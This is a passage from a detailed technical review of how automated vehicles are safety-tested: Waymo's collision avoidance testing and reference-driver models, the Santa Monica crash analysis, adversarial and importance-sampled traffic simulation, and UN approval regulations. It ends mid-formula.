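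A collision does not count if the car is standing still or the impact involves only its rear. For the other measure, Waymo estimates the probability that someone suffers an injury of level 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. A crash between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if this probability is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo set the threshold lower for children because the injury data did not account for age and the lower part of the vehicle is more likely to hit a child.

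Many scenarios don't affect the comparison between the ADS and the reference driver, because both avoid a crash or both have one, which adds the same amount to both collision totals. Waymo therefore runs the reference driver through each group of scenarios with several response times and tests whether its failure rates differ significantly. If they don't, most of the scenarios are too easy or too hard to distinguish good drivers from bad ones, and the engineers add more. They do this check without looking at how the ADS performed.

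Kusano and colleagues argue that adding more easy scenarios would not change the result because both drivers would pass them, but this is true only if the ADS has no fault that shows up in easy scenes. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software failed in a scene that would have been easy for an attentive driver. Kusano and colleagues recognize that such failures can happen and leave them to other parts of Waymo's safety work, such as hazard analysis and replaying ordinary driving with new software. A pass in Collision Avoidance Testing is therefore good evidence about difficult conflicts but weaker evidence about simple ones.

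The software for San Francisco and Phoenix met the rule for both collisions and serious injuries.

### How much the library missed

Before the driverless launch, Waymo's test cars drove in the two cities with an operator at the wheel. When the operator took over, engineers simulated what the ADS would have done otherwise. They then reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, and checked whether the library already contained each type. For 106 of the collisions (25%), it did not. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not considered.

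Kusano and colleagues conclude from this that the library already covered most conflicts and that road testing is a valuable check on it. Both conclusions are reasonable, but 25% is a large share to miss for a library built from a systematic list, national crash records and many years of Waymo's own testing. The missing scenes were fairly ordinary, such as a car pulling out of a driveway. The formal language could already describe such a car, so the gap was probably in the details of its path and timing.

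The engineers added scenarios for the missing types, which closed the gaps they had found but didn't show how many others remained. Kusano and colleagues write that the process converges on a representative set. To demonstrate this, they would need several batches of collisions, with a smaller share missing from the library each time, but they published the result of only one. If the 419 were a random sample of such collisions, about 21% to 30% of them would be missing from the original library. The share missing from the enlarged library could be much lower or only slightly lower, depending on how often the 106 types recur.

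The review was also limited to what the operators happened to encounter. A conflict that occurs once in ten million miles would probably not be among the 419, which is one reason developers also use adaptive search.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested both the ADS and the reference driver on real crashes. They collected records of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The firm's experts did not know that the work was for Waymo or what its purpose was. Scanlon and colleagues left out drivers whom the ADS could not replace, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. They then replaced one driver at a time with the ADS, the initiator in 52 cases and the responder in 39.

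When the ADS replaced the initiator, it avoided every crash because it did not make the original driver's mistake. In three of the cases where it replaced the responder, another vehicle struck the car from behind, and the ADS could do nothing to change the outcome. It avoided 20 other crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by noticing the other road user early and slowing down. The remaining 16 cases became conflicts that required hard braking or swerving, and Scanlon and colleagues used these to compare the ADS with NIEON.

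| Outcome in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| With a pedestrian, a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| At intersections | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The ADS avoided two crashes that NIEON did not. Both avoided ten others, and neither avoided another four. If the two were equally good, the ADS would do better in both of the cases where they differed one time in four by chance, so the collision count alone is weak evidence that it is better. The injury results are stronger evidence. In all six crashes that at least one of the two failed to prevent, the estimated injury risk was lower with the ADS, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times. Each of the six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, and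 the ADS did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

Sixteen conflicts from one Arizona suburb are a very small sample. All sixteen also came from crashes between human road users, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, and an ADS may get into kinds of trouble that people do not. Scanlon and colleagues published the study through the engineering body SAE International in April 2026 with the same headline figures as in 2022. Unless Waymo repeated the simulations and happened to get identical results, the figures are for software that was about four years old by then.

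### ReD, the 2026 reference driver

In 2026 Waymo introduced a more elaborate model called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON responds at a calculated time and then carries out one manoeuvre, whereas the driver in ReD can change its plan repeatedly as the situation develops. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the research behind ReD. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

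The model applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep surprise low, by seeking out what they expect and prefer. The preferences that Schumann and colleagues gave their simulated driver are to make progress, stay in lane, brake and steer gently, keep a safety margin and avoid collisions, or at least make them less severe. For each possible plan, the program calculates a quantity called expected free energy, and it selects the plan with the lowest value:

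expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when its expected outcome matches the driver's preferences, and high epistemic value when it would reduce uncertainty, for example by giving the driver a better view past an obstacle. Removing the epistemic term made little difference in the collision tests, since a driver about to crash has few chances to gather information.

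In one simulated run, the driver is following another car at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, with a gap of 1.5 seconds, when the car in front brakes hard. The model works from the size of that car in the driver's view and how fast that size grows, rather than from its exact speed, and the driver does not notice growth below a threshold. Noticing takes 0.6 seconds. Meanwhile, the program predicts many possible paths for the other car. It favours paths that obey traffic rules until the other car begins to break them.

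The driver's existing plan, to carry on, now leads to a probable crash. The program adds up how bad the plan looks from moment to moment, and after another 0.6 seconds the total reaches the threshold for making a new plan. The program compares only a few alternatives, because people under pressure cannot consider every option, and picks emergency braking. Moving the foot to the brake pedal takes 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

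Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three types of conflict. They tuned it by hand to match human behaviour in two of them, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. For the third, they kept the same settings and used data from a Canadian driving simulator in which another car turned right on a red light without yielding. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, which is good evidence that it can handle at least some situations it wasn't tuned for.

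The model also reproduced human failures. When the oncoming car headed straight at the driver, most people in a British simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. Letting it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced that figure to 51.6%. Removing its uncertainty about where the other car would go eliminated collisions in that scenario, but the model then no longer behaved like a person.

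These failures support the model as a theory of human behaviour but complicate its use as a safety benchmark. If the reference driver usually crashes in a scene, a car that also crashes there looks little worse by comparison. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, while Schumann and colleagues set out to model how people behave, including their hesitation and limited planning. Anyone who uses the model as a standard has to decide how much of that hesitation a competent driver may have.

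ReD runs automatically, so it can evaluate thousands of scenarios without analysts marking T1 and T2 in each. But all three tests involved other vehicles, which followed their paths regardless of what the driver did. Schumann and colleagues note that the model would need further visual cues to handle a pedestrian stepping into the street, and that it does not yet account for fog, darkness or glare.

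### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north at 17 miles per hour. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The car braked, hit her near its right front headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services and later gave the car directions to pull over.

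According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it touched her, while a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed. Waymo said the human figure came from its "peer-reviewed model" but did not name the model or show the calculation. The model was probably not ReD, because the journal did not accept the ReD paper until May and the tests in that paper included no pedestrians.

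The gap between 6 and 14 miles per hour corresponds to a small difference in reaction time. If both drivers brake as NIEON does, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes about 1.9 metres more than slowing from 17 to 14, and a car at 17 miles per hour covers that distance in a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim is plausible, since a computer can easily react a quarter of a second sooner than a person. This small difference also makes the human figure very sensitive to the response time in the model, which outsiders cannot check.

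The comparison assumes that the human would also have approached at 17 miles per hour. NIEON starts with the car's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict, and Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the model behind the 14 mph figure did too. But a careful person might have been driving more slowly. NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation five days after the crash, noted that it happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

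A slightly lower speed could have mattered more than a faster reaction. A rough calculation from rounded speeds suggests that the Waymo car would have avoided the collision if it had been driving two miles per hour slower. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, so the square fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. At 15 miles per hour the square is only 225, so a car braking from that speed at the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. The modelled human, starting from 15, would have hit her at about 11 or 12 miles per hour.

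The speed limit at the crash site was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably over the limit in that zone. That is possible, but the published figures do not establish it, because a car leaving the zone at exactly 15 miles per hour could reach 17 within 30 feet by accelerating gently. Newton also writes that investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not contain that finding, and in March the agency was still investigating every aspect of the crash.

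Under the 2022 pass rule, the ADS and the reference driver would tie in a scene like this, with one collision each. The ADS would score better only if the human's impact at 14 miles per hour exceeded the injury threshold for a child and the ADS's impact did not. The rule would not reward a car for approaching the queue more slowly unless it avoided the conflict entirely, because the reference driver would start from the same lower speed. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, a Waymo car had made contact with a child once before.

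Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo chose this design to measure the emergency response separately from the driving that leads up to it. They warn against using the results to judge how well the car avoids conflicts, and suggest a second reference model for that purpose. The shared starting speed often helps the reference driver, NIEON, which benefits from any slowing the ADS has already done. But in one of the 16 reconstructed conflicts, the original driver had been travelling just below the limit and the ADS drove at the limit, so NIEON started at the higher speed and had a greater injury risk than the original driver had faced.

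ReD may eventually provide the missing comparison. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into conflicts. An earlier version of the model dealt with drivers approaching places where their view was blocked, but Schumann and colleagues say that representing several road users hidden behind obstacles needs more work. A queue of tall vehicles on a school street can hide several road users in this way.

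### Who sets the standard, and what falls outside it

Waymo writes the scenarios, runs the simulator, chooses the reference driver's response time and decides whether the result is good enough. It also sets its own targets, which Kusano and colleagues say it keeps making stricter. It responds to doubts about this mainly by publishing its work. It also brought in an outside firm for the crash reconstructions and university researchers for ReD, and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies on common reference models. It has released the research code for the active inference model under a non-commercial licence. Researchers can therefore examine the human side of the comparison, but they cannot reproduce the car's score without Waymo's driving software.

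Collision Avoidance Testing also leaves out broken and degraded equipment. Every run assumes that the hardware is working normally, although the sensor data contain the usual noise. This assumption would not have hidden a fault like Uber's, which was in the software. Waymo tests equipment failures separately, through hazard analysis and checks of the vehicle's hardware and perception. This division is sensible, but a car can face an equipment fault and a traffic conflict at once, for instance when a child runs out just as a sensor is partly blocked. Separate tests could miss a failure that occurs only when the two coincide.

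The programme does not test for two other kinds of failure. The pass rule does not score what the car does after an impact, so it would not have caught the dragging in the Cruise crash. Because the other road user always makes the first mistake, the tests also do not cover the ADS's own mistakes, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into a construction zone.

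## Simulated traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan tried to estimate a crash rate, which a pass in Waymo's tests does not provide. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, they trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the vehicle under test, then corrected the crash count for how rarely real drivers make such manoeuvres. They report getting a reliable estimate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. If the correction works, the same runs can be used both to find failures and to estimate how often they would happen.

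### Ordinary traffic as the baseline

Feng and colleagues first built a model of normal driving from recordings that two University of Michigan programmes had made on public roads. Ten times a second, the model gives each simulated vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions, which are a left lane change, a right lane change and 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 metres per second squared. The simulator picks one action at random using these probabilities. The team had to replace the standard drivers in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, because SUMO's designers had made them unable to crash.

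With this baseline, one can measure a crash rate by running ordinary traffic for long enough. In the simplest experiment, a simulated car repeatedly drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about 37 times in about 234 million runs, a rate of 1.58 per ten million.

### How the traffic learns when to attack

In the trained version, nearly all vehicles still drive normally. At each moment, a formula estimates the chance of a crash within the next second or so and picks the vehicle that poses the greatest danger, along with its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability that this vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the network controls only the timing.

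The network learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical score. The score comes at the end of a run, and almost nothing that happened earlier affected it. If the program adjusts the network after every moment of every run, random noise from thousands of irrelevant moments obscures the few that affected the score.

Feng and colleagues remove uncritical moments from the training data, meaning those when the chance of a crash stays much the same whatever the other vehicles do next. The program joins the remaining critical moments as if they had followed each other directly, so the outcome of a run passes straight back to the decisions that led to it. They prove that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged and never makes the adjustments noisier. Under a further assumption, which they consider valid early in training, the noise shrinks in proportion to the share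 of moments kept.

They tested the idea on an easier task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for every crash. The filter discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the filtered data learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on everything made no progress. The filter removes data only from training, so the car still has to drive through every second of a test.

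### Counting each staged crash at its proper weight

Crashes in the trained traffic are far too frequent, so a plain count would be useless as a rate. The correction comes from importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating rare events. Let x stand for everything that happens in one run, p(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic, and q(x) for its probability in the trained traffic. After n runs, the estimate is

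crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all runs of 1[crash] × p(x)/q(x)

where 1[crash] equals one if the run ended in a crash and zero otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises this to once in ten. A crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If the network had several chances to intervene, the program multiplies the ratios for all of them, including the moments when the driver could have cut in but stayed in lane.

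The average of this estimate equals the true rate in ordinary simulated traffic, provided that the trained traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. How many runs it needs is a separate matter. Let c be the share of runs that end in a crash, and let v be the standard deviation of the crash weights divided by their mean. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 30% of the truth, the number of runs is roughly

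n ≈ (1.96/0.3)² × [(1 + v²)/c − 1]

The first factor is about 42.7. Suppose a car crashes once in a million runs in ordinary traffic. Every crash in that traffic has a weight of one, so v is zero, and the test needs about 43 million runs. If the trained traffic makes 1% of runs end in a crash and all the crashes have the same weight, about 4,200 runs are enough. Both tests yield about 43 crashes, and the number of crashes determines the precision.

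The saving shrinks quickly when the weights differ. Suppose half of the car's real risk comes from other drivers cutting in and half from drivers braking hard in front of it. The trained traffic still produces crashes in 1% of runs, but only one in a hundred of those crashes involves hard braking. Each braking crash then has about 100 times the weight of a cut-in crash, and the test needs about 108,000 runs instead of 4,200.

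A team that stopped at 4,200 runs would probably not notice the problem. It would see about 42 cut-in crashes and, two times out of three, no braking crashes. Its estimate would then be half the true rate, but the calculated margin of error would still look acceptable at 30%, because it is based only on the weights of the crashes that occurred.

Feng and colleagues designed the network's score to keep the weights even. A run scores zero unless it ends in a crash, in which case it scores the negative of its weight, multiplied by a second weight that corrects for how the team gathered the training data. Every crash therefore lowers the score, and lowers it more if the network had made that crash too unlikely. But the network could also improve its score by steering traffic away from crashes that are hard to estimate. When the team trained the network on traffic the network itself controlled,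 the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The team prevented this by gathering all the training data under a fixed rule, which carried out the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time regardless of what the network had learned.

### How much faster it was

The table gives the number of runs needed for an estimate within 30% of the truth at 90% confidence, the level Feng and colleagues used.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
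|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulation, 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulation, a German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first test, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times the ordinary rate. About 9,300 runs would have been enough if the weights had been equal, but the test took 91,000, so the weights still varied a good deal. By the formula above, their standard deviation was about three times their mean. The corrected crash rate still matched the rate from ordinary traffic, and the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact also matched within the precision of the experiment.

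These results are strong evidence that the correction works inside the simulator. However, the speed-up counts only test runs, not the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, a 2023 announcement of the study, reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles. That equals a factor of 10,000, several times more than any of the simulations achieved.

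### The track tests

For the last two rows, Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS, at two test sites in Michigan. There was no other real traffic on the tracks. A computer simulated the surrounding vehicles, tracked the Lincoln's position by radio and sent back the positions of the virtual cars, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln braked and steered in response to the virtual cars, and colliding with one did no damage.

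This arrangement tests real brakes, real steering and the planning software at very little risk. It is a much weaker test of perception. The team drew the virtual cars into the camera images, but Autoware received their positions directly from the simulation, so the test would not have revealed unstable classifications like those in Uber's software.

The speed-up of more than 100,000 applies only to simplified traffic. Feng and colleagues replaced the full driving model with simplified drivers because the track tests would otherwise still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team. The 156 and 117 runs therefore measure how the Lincoln performs in simplified traffic, and the 25 million and 21 million runs are estimates of what ordinary traffic would have required. For the detailed traffic model, the evidence supports a speed-up of 1,000 to 2,000.

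### When the test expects a different car

The formula that picks out dangerous moments needs a prediction of how the vehicle under test will react. Developers usually get this from a stand-in, a simple driving model that they can run freely. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which the stand-in was a poor match. A car overtook two slower vehicles, one of which might pull out in front of it, and the test was based on a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car. The estimate never settled on the true crash rate, because the stand-in stayed out of situations in which the car crashed and the traffic therefore hardly ever created them. The invented example with the missing braking crashes works the same way.

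Yang and colleagues fixed this by combining three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and conservative styles, so that the test includes situations that are dangerous for any one of them. The estimates for three different cars then agreed with those from ordinary traffic, but the test was only 27 to 36 times faster. Adjusting the mix to each car during the test raised this to between 43 and 46 times. In the 2023 study, one trained environment worked well for two car models, with a speed-up of about a thousand times for the second. That study used a different scenario and learning method, but the comparison still suggests that a developer who doesn't know how a car will fail should expect a much smaller speed-up than it reported.

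### When the driving model is wrong

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it matches their own simulation of ordinary traffic. Its accuracy for real roads depends on p(x), the model of how people drive. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, each crash caused by one cut-in gets half the weight it should, so the estimated rate of such crashes is half the true rate. For crashes that require two independent cut-ins, the estimate is a quarter of the true rate. More runs narrow the margin of error but do not correct the estimate. Behaviour to which the model assigns zero probability adds nothing to the estimate.

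Rare behaviour is the hardest to model, because even large recordings contain few examples of it. In their survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) criticize popular simulators for relying on simple rules or replayed recordings. They write that two sets of rules, the Intelligent Driver Model for following another car and MOBIL for changing lanes, poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary. Feng and colleagues used versions of these two, with added randomness, for their simplified track traffic.

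The study also covers only vehicles on roads of different shapes, with no weather or pedestrians, so neither the Tempe nor the San Francisco crash could have occurred in its simulations. Feng and colleagues say the method could cover other conditions if somebody collected the data.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

An engineer who wants to repair a car may have little use for a rate. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. It too uses reinforcement learning, but with a different reward. In its basic form, the reward r for action a in situation s is

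| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run is still going | r = log p(a given s) |
| The run reaches a failure | r = 0 |
| Time runs out without a failure | r = a large penalty, which can grow with the distance by which the car escaped |

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every unusual action lowers the program's total, and very unusual actions lower it a lot. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The program scores highest when it causes a failure with as little strange behaviour as possible, for example when a pedestrian starts to cross slightly early while the sensors are slightly off.

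The probability of the most likely crash sequence is a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose one sequence leads to a crash once in a billion runs, while a million variants of another each do so once in a trillion. Together the variants are a thousand times as likely as the single sequence, but adaptive stress testing would return the single sequence. Importance sampling adds up the probabilities of all of them. Adaptive stress testing is less affected by a faulty driving model, though. An error in p may put the failures in the wrong order, but the car still failed in the simulator, and an engineer can examine how.

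### The attacker who cannot lose

A program that is rewarded for crashes and not penalised for odd behaviour will find crashes that no driver could prevent. In the easier task set by Feng and colleagues, three vehicles boxed in the car under test. One cut in from the front right, one changed lanes behind it on the left and one accelerated behind it on the right. Real drivers are unlikely to coordinate like this, and the crash is weak evidence about the quality of the car's software. Before a developer acts on a simulated crash, someone has to establish whether the car could have avoided it, whether people drive like that, and whether the car was at fault.

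Importance sampling handles implausible behaviour by giving it a tiny weight. Most newer scenario generators do not calculate a weight, so they need another way to keep the attacker's behaviour plausible.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, let the tester adjust how strongly a simulated attacker is rewarded for obstructing the car. The tester sets an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. The attacker's reward for obstruction is multiplied by sin α, and its reward for progress on its own journey is multiplied by cos α. Further terms cover collisions and breaches of normal driving. At 0 degrees the attacker gets no reward for obstruction, and at 90 degrees it gets none for its own progress. A tester can increase α until the car starts to fail and compare two cars on the same scale. But α doesn't measure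 how often drivers behave that way, so a failure at 60 degrees could represent a situation that occurs weekly or one that never occurs.

### Was the crash avoidable?

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Harbin Institute of Technology and the car maker Changan, restricts the attacker's choices twice. Its traffic model is similar to a language model, but it predicts a vehicle's next movement instead of the next word. It chooses from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The attacker may use only the 20 combinations to which the model assigns the highest probability at that moment, which is meant to keep its driving humanlike.

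The program normally picks whichever of those 20 movements brings the attacker closest to the car under test. A second network estimates the worst outcome if the car drives as well as possible from then on. If that outcome is a collision, the program instead looks for a movement that makes a collision avoidable again. Cui and colleagues trained this second network on 300,000 simulated encounters.

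They then ran each of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public driving data twice. To test whether the attack was dangerous, the first run had the car repeat its recorded path without reacting. To test whether the car could escape, the second run used a planning program called DiffusionPlanner to drive it.

| Generator | Collisions without a reaction | Scenes DiffusionPlanner escaped |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
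| SaFeR without the second network | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| ADV-BMT, the rival with the most collisions | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The generator that caused the most collisions is the least useful here, because its attacks left the planner no escape in two-thirds of the scenes. Adding the second network slightly reduced collisions but made most of the scenes solvable. The limit of 20 movements also matters, because with a limit of ten the attacker caused collisions in only 20.3% of scenes. With 50, it caused slightly more collisions than with 20, but its speeds were much less like those of real drivers.

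If a planner escapes, the crash was avoidable, but if it fails, a better planner might still have escaped. Cui and colleagues also used DiffusionPlanner to generate some of the encounters from which the second network learned, so the 86.5% may overstate how well their method works. A driver who repeatedly makes the 20th most likely movement may be behaving very strangely over ten seconds, even if each movement is ordinary.

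*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses physics to judge whether a crash could be avoided. It calculates the shortest distances in which vehicles could stop if they reacted instantly and braked as hard as possible, and it allows for swerving. For example, two cars approaching head-on, each at 10 metres per second and able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, need 6.25 metres each to stop, so a gap of 12.5 metres is the limit for braking. A separate network learns which situations are risky for the particular car being tested. The attacker tries to create situations that are above the physical limit but that the car still fails to handle, and training steers it away whenever it is about to cross the limit.

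Across eight types of scenario, the attacker caused a collision in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the next best generator. But the three programs driving the car received only the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. Programs this limited will crash in many situations that an ordinary driver would handle.

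Ruan and colleagues also tested their method against stronger driving systems in a left turn across traffic, using 100 generated cases. The collision rate was 11% for the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator, 15% for a planner with perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and 16% for TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data. With KING, an older generator, the rates were 9%, 0% and 4%. The new method's rates are lower here than against weaker driving systems, but they are more interesting because they suggest that the method can find some failures in software with a reasonable view of the road. The difference also shows that a collision rate means little without a description of the car.

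There is some evidence that training on the scenarios can make a driving program safer. The team retrained one of the three simple programs on them and tested it on routes left out of its training. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on scenarios from the next best generator. The version trained on the team's scenarios did worse than the other when an obstacle appeared as the car drove straight or turned, but much better on lane changes.

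However, a crash can count as avoidable under the physical limit even if no real driver or ADS could have avoided it. The calculation assumes that the driver reacts instantly. In the head-on case it also assumes that the other vehicle brakes, but an attacker may accelerate instead. Waymo's reference driver would be a stricter test of whether a scenario is avoidable, because it has a human response time. None of these generators includes such a check.

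### Whose fault was it?

*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) introduces AdvScene, a program that chooses only one extra vehicle's starting position and its destination. Existing driving programs then control every vehicle, and none of them is designed to cause a crash. Wu, Wei and colleagues focus on the starting scene because recorded scenes often offer little to test. In Waymo's public data, the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the scenes, and in 30.39% there is nobody within 10 metres of it at the start.

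AdvScene's reward depends on which vehicle is at fault. It earns 1 point if the car under test causes a collision, 0.40 to 0.85 if that car comes within three seconds of hitting another vehicle, and nothing if another vehicle causes the collision. It loses a point for an invalid scene, such as one where the two cars collide within the first second.

Across 12 combinations of driving programs, the car under test caused a collision in 0.97% of AdvScene's scenes, compared with 0.15% of recorded ones. It collided in 4.20% of AdvScene's scenes overall, so even with this reward, it was at fault in fewer than a quarter of its crashes. SceneControl, a generator that places another vehicle close to the car by fixed rules, produced more than twice as many collisions as AdvScene, but the car caused only about a tenth of them.

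Under the simple rule for fault, the car is to blame if it was moving faster than half a metre per second and the impact was on its front edge. Waymo's car would therefore be at fault in Santa Monica whatever the girl did, while a car that swerved sideways into its neighbour would not be, so a tester would still have to examine each crash. Wu and colleagues also found that AdvScene's training on one driving program does not carry over to others. Developers would have to retrain it for each system, and perhaps for each major release. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with their stand-ins.

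### Do simulated failures recur on a track?

A crash in simulation may result from the simulator's inaccuracies rather than a fault in the driving software. The most direct way to check is to stage the same scene with a real car, as Fremont, Kim and colleagues did in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They searched a simulator for encounters with a pedestrian that Baidu's automated driving system, Apollo, handled safely or unsafely, then repeated some of them at a test site in California. About three-fifths of the encounters that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine-tenths of the safe ones were also safe there. The sample was small, and the simulator and the version of Apollo they used are now several generations old.

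The result supports using simulation to choose which scenarios to stage on a track, but gives much weaker support for using it to estimate a crash rate. The track tests by Feng and colleagues do not show whether such estimates are reliable, because the traffic was simulated there too and the car did not have to detect it. Waymo's track check covers only the company's own software and soft targets.

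If a simulated crash doesn't recur on the track, the team can remove it from the count, which lowers the estimated crash rate. But if the car gets through a simulated run that would have ended in a crash on the track, the run enters the formula as a zero, which no weight can correct. These false passes can matter a great deal because safe runs far outnumber crashes in ordinary traffic. For a car that crashes once in a million simulated runs, one false pass per million would make the true rate twice the simulated one. To find errors that rare, a team would have to stage scenes that the simulator considers safe, and the search methods described here are designed to avoid such scenes.

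## The United Nations rules for approving automated driving

Waymo chooses the scenarios its cars must pass and the reference driver it compares the cars with. In Europe and Japan, among other places, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a car with an automated driving system (ADS), so a public authority has to make these choices or check them. The authority also needs a way to test whether the car is safe enough when other people make mistakes, which is a very general aim.

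Many of the rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. Its Regulation No. 157, from 2021, covers only keeping a car in its lane on a motorway, and includes a numerical model of a good driver. Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving in general and lets the manufacturer set most of the numbers.

### What Regulation No. 157 requires

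An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes without supervision, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. If that person doesn't respond, the system must stop the car. The original text, which the car-industry information service MarkLines reproduces, limited the system to 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a June 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

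The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". "Foreseeable" limits the situations that the developer has to prepare for, and "preventable" limits what the car has to achieve in them. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) points out that the regulation does not quantify this phrase, so developers and authorities might disagree about what it means. The regulation does give some guidance on "preventable", which covers collisions that a skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided in simulation.

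### The model driver in a cut-in

In a cut-in, a car in the next lane moves into the gap in front of the vehicle under test. The regulation's basic driver model responds in fixed steps:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car counts as cutting in | Once it is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| The driver perceives the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds |
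| Braking builds up to its maximum | 0.6 seconds |
| Maximum braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared |

The model treats a cut-in as dangerous if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. The modelled driver can brake but not swerve. Japanese experts derived the model's values from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023).

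Suppose that the vehicle under test is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves in front of it. The gap closes at v = 5.56 metres per second. Let b be the maximum braking and τ the time it takes to build up. To avoid a collision, the model driver needs a gap of at least

v × (0.4 + 0.75) + (vτ − bτ²/6) + (v − bτ/2)²/(2b)

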